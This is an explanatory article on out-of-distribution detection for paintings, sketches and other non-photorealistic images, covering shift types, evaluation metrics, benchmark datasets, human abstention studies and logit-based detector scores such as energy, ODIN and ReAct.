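# Out-of-Distribution Detection for Paintings, Sketches and Other Non-Photorealistic Images

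## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and which images count as non-photorealistic?

An out-of-distribution detector is a rule that scores an image and flags it if the score is too low. It works alongside an image classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to name what a picture shows. The detector picks out pictures unlike those examples so that the classifier can abstain (return no class). An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Each study has to decide which differences count, and for paintings and sketches that decision determines whether flagging an image is correct or a mistake.

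A standard classifier must assign every image to one of the classes on its list. It computes a number for each class (a logit), converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%, and picks the class with the highest probability. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Without a way to reject images, it labels every selfie as a dish. Classifiers are usually trained under what the survey calls the closed-world assumption, that images in use will come from the same distribution as the training images.

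One might hope that a classifier would at least give low probabilities to an image that fits nothing on its list. Often it doesn't. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, cite an older finding that random noise, fed to a classifier of handwritten digits, got a class probability of 91%. They explain such overconfidence with conditional probability. The classifier's output takes for granted that the image is in-distribution:

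p(class | in-distribution, image) = p(class and in-distribution | image) / p(in-distribution | image)

Suppose an image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being an in-distribution horse. The classifier reports 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%, for "horse", because it assumes that the image is in-distribution. A detector has to estimate how likely that assumption is to be true.

The detector compares the score s(x) of an image x with a threshold τ. In the form that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) use in *ImageNet-OOD*, it accepts x as in-distribution if s(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD if s(x) < τ, so a higher score means "more in-distribution". The score can be as simple as the classifier's highest class probability. Whoever runs the system picks the threshold, and raising it flags more strange images but also more ordinary photographs.

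### Two kinds of shift, four images

Four images are enough to show what can go wrong with a classifier trained on photographs of horses and some other things, but not teapots: a photograph of a horse, a sketch of a horse, a photograph of a teapot and a sketch of a teapot.

The sketch of the horse shows a known class in an unfamiliar style. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but the correct label for any given image does not, P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x). The photograph of the teapot is an example of semantic shift, because it belongs to a class with no training examples. The sketch of the teapot has both kinds of shift.

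Hsu and colleagues, who call covariate shift "non-semantic shift", applied this scheme to a large image collection. They split its 345 classes into halves A and B and trained a classifier only on photographs from half A ("real-A"). The other three kinds of image were sketches from half A ("sketch-A"), photographs from half B ("real-B") and sketches from half B ("sketch-B").

What a detector ought to do with the four depends on the task.

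| Image | Shift | Flag it, if the aim is to find non-photographs? | Flag it, if the aim is to find new classes? | Flag it, if the aim is to find the classifier's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | none | no | no | only if the classifier gets it wrong |
| Sketch of a horse | covariate | yes | no | only if the classifier gets it wrong |
| Photograph of a teapot | semantic | no | yes | yes |
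| Sketch of a teapot | both | yes | yes | yes |

The last two columns are called new-class detection and failure detection. In new-class detection, the subject of an image determines whether it is OOD, regardless of the classifier. In failure detection, as Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe it, an image is in-distribution if the classifier labels it correctly and OOD if not. The same horse sketch can therefore be OOD for one classifier and in-distribution for another.

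Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to detect new classes. In their survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues treat this semantic shift as the mainstream target and expect a classifier to cope with a change of style, so by that convention a detector that flags the horse sketch has made an error. They allow exceptions where a model should answer only for inputs exactly like its training data, such as medical images and privacy-sensitive uses. They also define OOD images more broadly as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under that definition, drawings can count as OOD if someone doesn't want a photo classifier to label them.

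The border between the two shifts is less clear than the formulas suggest. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a picture of a cat. The cat belongs to a new class if the "dog" class means only dogs, but the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which would make the cat an unusual example of a known class. The same problem could arise with drawings. For instance, it isn't obvious that the class "mouse" includes a cartoon mouse in trousers.

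### AUROC and the catch rate

Papers mostly report two numbers for a detector, and the two can give very different impressions.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution image scores above a randomly chosen OOD image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose a detector meant to flag sketches gives four photographs scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5, and four sketches scores of 7, 4, 3 and 2. There are 16 possible pairs of a photograph and a sketch. The photographs at 9 and 8 each score above all four sketches, which makes 8 correct pairs. Those at 6 and 5 each score above every sketch except the one at 7, which makes 6 more. So 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 87.5%.

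AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of photographs accepted (vertical axis) against the share of sketches accepted by mistake (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls. In this example, the curve climbs to 50% of the photographs before any sketch is accepted. It then moves across to 25% of the sketches, climbs to 100% of the photographs, and stays flat to the end. The area under it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, the same figure as before.

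AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. The catch rate at 95% acceptance is the share of OOD images that a detector flags when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Researchers call this TNR@TPR95, or report FPR95, which is 100% minus the catch rate. A detector that scores images at random has a catch rate of 5%, since it also accepts 95% of OOD images.

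A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no sketches at this threshold. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs score above every sketch and the other 10 score below every sketch. The AUROC is 90%. But to accept 95 of the photographs, the threshold must be low enough to include some of the 10 low scorers. Every sketch then scores above the threshold, so the detector accepts them all and the catch rate is zero.

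Real cases are less extreme, though the gap is still large. In one of Hsu and colleagues' tests on small photographs, using the highest class probability as the score gave an AUROC of 79.0% but a catch rate of 25.3%. Their own method reached an AUROC of 97.6% and a catch rate of 87.8% on the same images, so it still missed about one OOD image in eight.

Neither number depends on how common OOD images are, which matters a lot in practice. If a detector set to accept 95% of photographs receives 1,000 photographs and 10 sketches, it rejects about 50 photographs to catch at most 10 sketches.

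### The image collections

Five collections supply most of the photographs and drawings in the tests.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1,281,167 for training, 50,000 for validation, 100,000 for testing | 1,000 | photographs |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 of ImageNet's | paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys, sculptures and other styles |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | ImageNet's 1,000 | black-and-white sketches |
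| DomainNet | about 0.6 million | 345 | 172,947 photographs, 172,500 doodles, 72,266 paintings, 69,128 sketches, 51,605 infographics, 48,129 clip-art images |
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons, 3,929 sketches |

ImageNet-1K is the usual training set, and "in-distribution" very often means "like ImageNet-1K". According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the dataset's makers searched Flickr and other search engines for each class name and its synonyms, in several languages, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check every candidate image. A later check of 1,500 test images found 5 wrong labels. The classes are fine-grained and include 120 dog breeds. The set is not purely photographic, although annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain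 Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a style classifier identified at least 0.4% of the training images (some 5,000) as paintings, drawings and the like, or 1.2% with a looser setting.

The R in ImageNet-R stands for "renditions", a word that some papers use for non-photorealistic images generally. To collect the images for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) searched mainly Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "origami", "tattoo" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers selected the true matches, and graduate students checked them again. The team kept to 200 classes partly because some subjects, such as strawberries, are easier to find in art than others, such as radiators, and partly to avoid requiring anyone to distinguish drawings of very similar classes, such as Norwich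 and Norfolk terriers.

Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, with results limited to black and white. They cleaned the results by hand, keeping 50 images per class, and added flipped and rotated copies to classes left with fewer than 50. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from an earlier collection, with mirrored duplicates removed. That collection appears to be ImageNet-Sketch, and if so, results on the two datasets are not fully independent.

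DomainNet and PACS include photographs alongside other styles of the same classes, so a study can train on one style and test on another. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, built DomainNet from web searches such as "aeroplane painting". Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours filtering the results and kept an image only if two of them agreed on it, which cut 1.2 million pictures to 423,500. The doodles, 500 per class, come instead from players of the online game "Quick, Draw!". The paper gives a total of 569,010 images in one place, but its parts add up to about 596,000. The table uses the counts from *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), which sum to 586,575.

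PACS is much smaller. It is named after its four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Its seven classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Li, Yang and colleagues assembled it from existing photo and sketch collections and from Google Images for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). They chose styles that range in abstraction from photographs to sketches. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) gives the number of images in each style.

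Annotators filtered these images by hand and discarded any they could not match to the class in question, so ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the web-gathered part of DomainNet should contain few drawings that people can't identify. The datasets are therefore useful for testing whether a detector responds to a change of style, but of little use for testing how it handles such drawings.

### Where photographs end

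A non-photorealistic image is a painting, sketch, cartoon, illustration or similar depiction that does not look like a photograph. The definition is based on appearance rather than how the image was made, because a classifier receives only pixels. It works for clear cases but quickly becomes hard to apply beyond them.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random images from a web-scraped collection and 12,000 more from the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on texture. Images that preserve fine-grained texture count as natural, while those with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. High-quality computer renders and photographs with minor filters are therefore natural. Collages, photographs with large stylized elements and images that are mostly text are ambiguous. By the same logic, a filter strong enough to flatten fur into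 patches of colour should make a photograph a rendition, though the exact threshold is unclear.

Toys, sculptures and origami are harder to classify. ImageNet-R includes them as renditions, but a picture of a plush panda is an ordinary photograph of an object that is itself the rendition. The photograph preserves the texture of the plush but not that of a real panda.

Photographs of paintings raise the same problem, and nearly every digital image of an oil painting is a photograph or scan of one. People will usually call the image a painting if the canvas fills the frame, but they will probably call it a photograph of a room if the canvas hangs above a sofa. The label changes somewhere between these two cases, and texture is a poor guide to where, because a sharp photograph of a painted horse still shows brushstrokes where a real horse would have hair.

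These borderline kinds appear in the benchmarks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that in many test sets at least 5% of the images fall on the wrong side of their line, and they single out ImageNet-R and DomainNet's photographs, paintings, clip art and infographics. Such images limit the score a detector can reach. If 5% of a "painting" set are really photographs, a detector that separated the two styles perfectly would still rank those images at chance against other photographs, so its AUROC would be about 97.5% and its catch rate about 95%.

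## When do people decline to classify a painting or a drawing?

People decline to classify a picture for at least three reasons: they can't tell what it shows, they can tell but none of the available classes fits, or they know which class fits but their instructions exclude paintings and drawings. For example, someone sorting pictures into "bird" and "bicycle" might decline a scribble because they can't make it out, a sketch of a teapot because it is neither a bird nor a bicycle, and a clear sketch of a robin only because they were told not to accept drawings.

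When people decline to classify a picture, it has no class, whatever their reason. A dataset that records only this result can't show why they declined, so it helps to look at the questions they were asked.

### Birds, bicycles and depictions of birds

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which some teams build classifiers and others try to fool them. Attackers could submit any image, so the organisers needed human judges to decide what it showed. In most research of this kind, the attacker makes small changes to an image whose label is already known, so the label carries over. The judges would say whether each image was clearly a bird, clearly a bicycle, or "ambiguous / not obvious", which the organisers thought people could do reliably for any image.

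At least three judges look at each image and say whether it contains "a bird, or a depiction of a bird". The instructions list toys, paintings, stuffed animals and cartoons as examples of depictions. The judges then answer the same question about bicycles. For each question, they can answer definitely yes, probably yes, probably no or definitely no. They should give a definite answer only if they are confident that no other judge would say the opposite.

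A judge who rules out one class and thinks the other may be present goes on to a second stage. The judge marks the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle, then answers true or false to three statements:

- The whole object is inside the frame.
- Nothing covers any part of it.
- It is a real, live bird or a real bicycle, and not a painting, drawing, sculpture, toy, stuffed animal or other depiction. A photorealistic rendering is acceptable.

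An image passes only if every judge gives the required answer to every question and the object takes up at least half of the picture.

A judge shown an oil painting of a robin would answer "definitely yes" for the bird and "definitely no" for the bicycle, mark the robin's pixels, and then answer "false" to the last statement because the image is a painting. That answer alone disqualifies the image, even though the judge has already recognised and located the bird and predicted that the other judges will recognise it too.

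The table applies the rules to some invented images, each with a large object in full view.

| Image | Bird, or depiction of one? | Bicycle, or depiction of one? | Real, live bird? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a robin | definitely yes | definitely no | true | accepted |
| Photorealistic rendering of a robin | definitely yes | definitely no | acceptable | accepted |
| Oil painting of a robin | definitely yes | definitely no | false | rejected as a depiction |
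| Photograph of a toy robin | definitely yes | definitely no | false | rejected as a depiction |
| Scribble that may be a robin | not sure | definitely no | makes no difference | rejected as unclear |
| Photograph of a teapot | definitely no | definitely no | question not reached | rejected because neither class fits |
| Photograph of a robin on a bicycle | definitely yes | definitely yes | question not reached | rejected because both classes fit |

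The judges accept the rendering, which did not come from a camera, and reject the photograph of the toy, so they are not simply separating photographs from other images. Because both images look like photographs, a detector that goes by appearance would agree with the judges about the rendering but probably disagree about the toy.

The judges also reject good photographs if the bird's tail is outside the frame or a twig crosses its wing. Such photographs still clearly show a bird. Brown and colleagues wanted images whose label no one could dispute, and the ban on depictions seems to serve the same purpose as these rules. The judges' decisions show that people can recognise a painted bird and reject it when asked to, but not that they would do so unprompted.

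The judges' answers distinguish between the reasons for rejecting an image, but the final label combines them. The painting, the scribble and the teapot are all labelled as outside the dataset, and the paper doesn't report how many images were rejected for each reason.

### When researchers decide that people would abstain

*VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark meant to measure how closely classifiers match human judgement, makes a similar exclusion. Its ten classes are familiar mammals, including the tiger, the zebra and the human. Each of its two test sets has 900 images, including 100 drawings, sculptures and other images that don't look like photographs, such as a zebra printed on clothing. The correct response to all 100 is to abstain.

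Lee and colleagues assume that qualified people always abstain from classifying drawings. Their benchmark puts drawings in a group defined that way, but they didn't ask anyone about the drawings. They collected crowdworkers' answers only for a different part of the benchmark, 200 photographs that they had cropped, blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded.

The assumption is also odd because the drawings came from DomainNet and ImageNet-R, which consist mostly of images that people had already matched to a class. A drawing of an elephant could enter the benchmark because annotators agreed that it showed an elephant, and then receive the label "abstain".

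Lee and colleagues say they wanted to avoid disputes over abstract art, such as someone claiming that a box with four sticks underneath and a wavy line on the side is an elephant. This worry is reasonable for drawings that crude, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a careful drawing of an elephant, which most people could name at once.

The crowdworkers who judged the degraded photographs could decline to classify an image by choosing "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable" instead of one of the ten mammals. About 134 people judged each image, and they agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the "none" option combines two reasons for declining, since someone who clearly saw a truck and someone who saw only a grey blur would both choose it.

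### ImageNet's rule and its opposite

The best-known exclusion of paintings and drawings is ImageNet's, which matters most because so many classifiers are trained on it. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the instruction to annotators as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) repeats the wording and attributes it to a 2012 work by Deng, one of ImageNet's creators. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) separately confirms the exclusion. It describes ImageNetV2, a new test set built to match the original, and reproduces the task pages that workers saw in both projects. Both sets of directions told workers to exclude drawings or paintings.

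ImageNet's workers saw a batch of candidate images with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and had to verify which images contained that object. They did not choose a class from a list. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that an image joined the class only if it won a convincing majority of the votes. A worker checking candidates for "horse" who followed the directions would not select a clear drawing of a horse, an unreadable smear or a photograph of a teapot, so we can't tell from the votes which of these the worker recognised. The same paper acknowledges that some workers did not follow the directions. This may be how a few thousand paintings and drawings got into the training set.

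The instruction was a rule for collecting data. It explains why an ImageNet classifier has seen so few drawings, which makes them out-of-distribution for it in the sense of covariate shift. It doesn't show that the classifier should refuse to classify drawings, because that depends on what its users want. People who build a collection of photographs may have no view on whether it should.

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the ImageNetV2 task page but reversed the instruction, asking workers to select renditions, such as the true cartoon lighthouses in a search for "lighthouse cartoon". Workers from the same online marketplace, using a similar page, would thus leave out a cartoon lighthouse for ImageNetV2 and select it for ImageNet-R. The cartoon is just as recognisable in both projects, so the difference comes from the directions.

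A more recent set of questions, used for *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of synthetic images, does not treat unusual style as a reason to reject an image. Workers first said whether they could recognise a named object, with a warning that it might have "rare backgrounds, textures, materials, or styles". They then said whether the object could be used as the thing named, so an image might be rejected if the object could not serve that function. Workers would presumably recognise a teapot knitted from wool, for example, but say that it could not be used as a teapot.

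### How well people name sketches, silhouettes and stylised images

If the instructions don't exclude depictions and a suitable class is available, people have reason to decline only when they can't tell what a picture shows. The best evidence on how often that happens comes from laboratory tests in which people name images quickly.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports 85,120 trials with 90 observers. Observers sat in a darkened room and saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. They then clicked on one of 16 broad categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. Before the test, everyone practised on 320 undistorted images with feedback. In five of the 17 image sets, the images had a changed style or lacked much of their detail.

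| Image set | What the observers saw | Observers | Trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | drawings from ImageNet-Sketch | 7 | 800 |
| Stylised images | images repainted by software in the style of a painting | 5 | 800 |
| Edge images | images reduced to their edges | 10 | 160 |
| Silhouettes | the outer shape of an object | 10 | 160 |
| Cue-conflict images | the shape of one object with the texture of another | 10 | 1,280 |

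The experiment had no "I don't know" button, and observers were told to give their best guess if unsure. It therefore measures how well people can name a picture when they have to, but it doesn't measure when they would rather decline.

In a newer analysis of the same data, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared human accuracy on 65 kinds and strengths of distortion with accuracy on undistorted images. Accuracy on the undistorted images averaged 2.14 on a log-odds scale, where an accuracy a becomes ln(a / (1 − a)). This corresponds to about 89%, so people with only 200 milliseconds to look misnamed about one ordinary image in nine. Random clicking would be right 1 time in 16, or about 6%.

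Sketches were one of only 7 conditions, out of 65, in which accuracy did not differ significantly from this baseline, which is striking for pictures without colour and with little texture. The result is weaker than it sounds because there were only seven observers and Xu and colleagues used a strict 1% threshold. The adjusted p-value for sketches was 0.016, so they would have reported a difference under the more usual 5% threshold. The data support the claim that people name sketches about as well as photographs, but they don't show that the two are equally easy.

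Hendrycks and colleagues cite older research in which people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for comparing neural networks with human vision, also treats it as established that people easily identify line drawings and silhouettes, while networks struggle with both.

Stylised images were harder, and accuracy on them differed significantly from the baseline even at the strict threshold (adjusted p = 0.0025). Xu and colleagues sorted all conditions into four groups by human difficulty. Stylised images fell into the second-hardest group, where people do clearly worse than on undistorted images but still much better than chance. In the original study, too, stylised images were among the sets on which some models did better than people, whereas people did better than the models on sketches, silhouettes and edge images.

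The reason could be that the software that repaints an image covers it in brushstrokes unrelated to the object, while a sketch artist keeps the lines that help identify it. If so, stylised images poorly represent real paintings, whose artists usually want viewers to recognise the subject. None of the five sets contains real paintings, so the results don't show how well people can name their subjects. The sketches come from the hand-cleaned ImageNet-Sketch, so probably few of them are unreadable.

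### Why accuracy doesn't show how often people would decline

Errors in these tests don't show which images people would have declined to classify, because an error can arise in different ways. If observers name 90% of a set of sketches correctly, for example, they would not necessarily have declined to classify the other 10%.

- If they were certain about some sketches and guessed blindly among 16 categories on the rest, they must have guessed on about 11% of them (since 15 out of 16 blind guesses are wrong, 0.107 × 15/16 = 0.10).
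- If all their errors came from sketches where they were torn between two categories, such as cat and dog, they were torn on 20% and guessed right on half of those.
- If they were sure of every answer and simply mistaken about 10%, they wouldn't have declined at all.

The same accuracy could therefore result whether people declined none of the sketches, a tenth of them or a fifth. People may also make mistakes confidently. Xu and colleagues found that when two people misnamed the same stylised image, they chose the same wrong category comparatively often for such difficult images. They suggest that some distortions create a "false lead", which draws different viewers to the same wrong answer. Someone who follows a false lead may see no reason to decline.

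Neither experiment measured how often people would decline to name a drawing if they were free to. Geirhos and colleagues showed people drawings but didn't let them decline, and Lee and colleagues, who did allow it, used no drawings. The first two bird-or-bicycle questions would be a good way to find out, because they let judges say they are unsure before anyone mentions style.

Whether people decline would also depend on the list of classes. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, and most people don't know the names of that many, so Geirhos and colleagues used 16 broad categories instead. Someone who instantly sees that a sketch shows a dog may not know the breed, and even an expert may struggle if the artist has left out the coat and the colour. The high accuracy on sketches shows that people can recognise the kind of object, but it is little evidence that they could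 choose among ImageNet's finer classes.

### What a detector would have to imitate

A detector that is supposed to abstain where people do has a different job depending on why they decline.

If people decline because they can't tell what a picture shows, the detector has to predict whether people would recognise the subject. Style is a weak clue to this. The subject of an abstract painting may be harder to recognise than that of a typical photograph, but a bicycle is easier to recognise in a clean cartoon than in a photograph taken in the dark. The results on sketches suggest that even a drastic change of style can leave recognition largely intact.

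If people decline to classify an image because no class fits, the detector needs to detect new classes. The image's style doesn't help with this, because a teapot is neither a bird nor a bicycle whether it is photographed, painted or sketched.

Style alone can justify a refusal only when the instructions exclude depictions. A detector that reliably recognises brushstrokes, pencil lines and flat colour could then reject paintings, sketches and cartoons without identifying what they show. It still wouldn't reproduce all of the bird-or-bicycle judgements, because to reject a photograph of a toy or bronze robin it would have to identify what the object is made of, which the style of the image doesn't show.

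A bird-or-bicycle classifier might receive 100 sketches, of which 70 clearly show a bird or a bicycle, 20 show other things and 10 are unreadable. Under the rules of Brown and colleagues, judges must refuse every sketch, so a detector that flags all 100 agrees with them every time. If the judges may accept drawings, as ImageNet-R's annotators did, the same detector agrees with them on only 30 and wrongly refuses 70. The detector gives the sketches the same scores in both cases, so a high catch rate on sketches is evidence of human-like abstention only if the judges were told to refuse sketches.

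## How do detectors built on a classifier score an image, and what does a sketch do to the score?

Most detectors built on a classifier compute their score from numbers the network already produces when it classifies an image. They differ in which numbers they use and in the formula that combines them. None of these numbers measures whether an image is a photograph, so a sketch gets a low score only if its style changes them in a way that affects the formula's result.

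Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a horse. Its layers turn the pixels into one list of numbers after another. The last list before the logits holds the features, of which ResNet-18, a small standard network, has 512. The network then computes a logit for each class as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

logit_i = w_i · h + b_i

Here h is the list of features, w_i is the list of weights for class i, and b_i is the constant. A feature typical of horses will tend to have a large weight for "horse" and a small or negative one for "bicycle". Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

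p_i = exp(logit_i) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)

The detectors below compute their scores from the classifier's probabilities, logits or features. Other detectors use earlier layers or a separate model of the images.

### Scores from the probabilities and logits

Three invented images show how the formulas differ. The classifier has three classes: horse, donkey and bicycle. A clear photograph of a horse gets logits of (9, 2, 1), and a sketch of a horse gets (4, 2, 1). A photograph of a horse with unusually long ears gets (9, 8.5, 1), because the ears raise the donkey logit.

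The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max_i p_i, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They found that it tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified or OOD ones. The score is 0.999 for the clear photograph, 0.844 for the sketch and 0.622 for the torn photograph. Any threshold that flags the sketch as OOD, such as 0.9, would also flag the torn photograph.

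The probability depends only on the gaps between the logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit gives

max probability = 1 / Σ_j exp(−gap_j)

where gap_j is how far class j falls behind the top class (zero for the top class itself). The sketch's "horse" logit is weak, but it leads by 2 and 3. The torn photograph has a strong "horse" logit that leads "donkey" by only 0.5, so its probability is lower.

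When a classifier has many similar classes, it often spreads its probability for a photograph over several of them. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that this can happen because the exact class is hard to determine, not because the image is unfamiliar. ImageNet, for example, has 120 dog breeds. They propose using the largest logit as the score, max_i logit_i, which gives 9, 4 and 9 for the three images. With a network trained on ImageNet, this raised the AUROC against photographs of surface textures from 80% to 87%, and the catch rate from 32% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten fairly distinct classes, the average AUROC hardly changed (90.08% against 90.22%). The contrast fits their explanation, since CIFAR-10 has few similar classes.

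The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as the log-sum-exp:

score = log Σ_j exp(logit_j)

The score is the energy with its sign reversed, so a low energy means a high score. The clear photograph scores 9.00, the sketch 4.17 and the torn photograph 9.47. The torn photograph therefore scores higher than the sketch, whereas under softmax it scores lower. It also scores higher than the clear photograph, because strong evidence for "donkey" adds to the total instead of reducing the score for "horse", as it does under softmax.

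An exact formula links the two scores:

log(max probability) = max logit − log-sum-exp

For the sketch, this is 4 − 4.17 = −0.17, and exp(−0.17) is 0.844 again. Both 4 and 4.17 measure the strength of the evidence, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the information about overall strength from the softmax probability. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number got softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

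Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score raised the average share of images detected with a CIFAR-10 classifier from 49% to 67%. Average AUROC rose by one point, to 91.9%, but on photographs of textures AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Energy is less closely aligned with an image's probability under the training distribution than Liu and colleagues suggest when they argue that this alignment also makes energy better in theory. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the class probabilities nor the usual training loss, so the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. The loss does fall when the correct class's logit gains a larger lead over the others. If three logits start out equal, the loss pushes the correct one up by two units for every unit it pushes each of the others down. As a result, the largest logit on training images tends to grow, and energy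 grows with it, but nothing in this process trains the network to recognize unlikely images.

### ODIN and the average gap

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, which keeps the softmax score but makes two changes to it.

They begin by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

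S(x; T) = max_i exp(logit_i / T) / Σ_j exp(logit_j / T)

Ordinary softmax has T = 1, and ODIN often uses 1,000. At that temperature all three probabilities are close to one third: 0.3350 for the clear photograph, 0.3339 for the sketch and 0.3343 for the torn photograph. The differences are tiny, but detection depends only on the order of the scores, and the torn photograph now ranks above the sketch.

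At T = 1, one close rival such as "donkey" can lower the probability almost by itself. At a high temperature, each rival affects the score in proportion to the gap between its logit and the top logit, so the order of the scores depends almost entirely on the average gap. That average is 7.5 for the clear photograph, 2.5 for the sketch and 4.25 for the torn photograph. Liang and colleagues found that raising the temperature helped up to about 100 and made little difference after that.

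*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores an image by LogitGap, the average difference between the largest logit and the others. The paper reports that in-distribution and OOD images often have a similar average logit, but that OOD images have a lower maximum logit and higher logits for the other classes.

Flatter logits are a particular problem for the energy score when there are many classes. Suppose a 1,000-class classifier gives a photograph a top logit of 9 and all the others 0, while a sketch gets a top logit of 4 and all the others 2. The energy scores are nearly the same, 9.12 and 8.91, because the small contributions from the sketch's other 999 classes add up. The gap between the top logit and the average of the others is 9 for the photograph and only 2 for the sketch.

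Like softmax at any temperature, the average gap ignores the overall level of the logits. A second sketch, with logits of (4, −3, −4), shows this weakness.

| Score | Clear photograph (9, 2, 1) | Torn photograph (9, 8.5, 1) | Sketch (4, 2, 1) | Second sketch (4, −3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.999 | 0.622 | 0.844 | 0.999 |
| Softmax at T = 1,000 | 0.3350 | 0.3343 | 0.3339 | 0.3350 |
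| Average gap | 7.5 | 4.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Largest logit | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Energy | 9.00 | 9.47 | 4.17 | 4.00 |

Every logit of the second sketch is 5 lower than the corresponding logit of the clear photograph. The first three scores are the same for both images, but the last two separate them easily. If a sketch weakens the evidence for every class equally, the classifier will be as confident about it as about a photograph.

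ODIN's other change is to the image. Before computing the final score, it shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here ∇ₓ log S is the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the log score. To a first approximation, the log score rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of these effects. An ε of 0.001 raises the log score by 0.5 for an image whose sum is 500 and by 0.2 for one whose sum is 200. Liang and colleagues found that in-distribution images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images, even those with the same softmax score, so the shift moves the two groups' scores apart.

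In one test with a CIFAR-10 classifier, the two changes together raised the catch rate from 65.3% to 95.7%. The gain was much smaller when Liang and colleagues trained three networks on 80 of the classes in CIFAR-100 and tested them on the other 20. Catch rates rose from 16–20% to 19–22%. All the classes came from the same collection, so the new images probably differed from the old ones in little besides their subject.

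Those results also depend on tuning. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD collection, using 1,000 of its images. Hsu and colleagues fixed T at 1,000 instead and chose the ε that most raised the scores of in-distribution images. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on house numbers, they report a catch rate of 70.6% for the original ODIN and 35.3% for their version, tuned without OOD images. Likewise, a detector could catch many sketches partly because its makers tuned it on sketches.

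### Capping and pruning the features

The energy score can be misleading because a few unusually large features, from which the logits are computed, can produce a high logit for an unfamiliar image. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found this pattern in ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet. The features had fairly similar average values on ImageNet photographs, but a small number had sharp peaks on unfamiliar images.

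Their remedy is to cap every feature at a value c before the network computes the logits:

h̄ = min(h, c)

Suppose three features each have a weight of 2 for "horse". A horse photograph with features (0.9, 1.0, 0.8) gets a logit of 5.4, while an unfamiliar image with features (0.1, 0.2, 3.0) gets a higher logit of 6.6. Capping each feature at 1 leaves the photograph's logit at 5.4 and lowers the other image's to 2.6.

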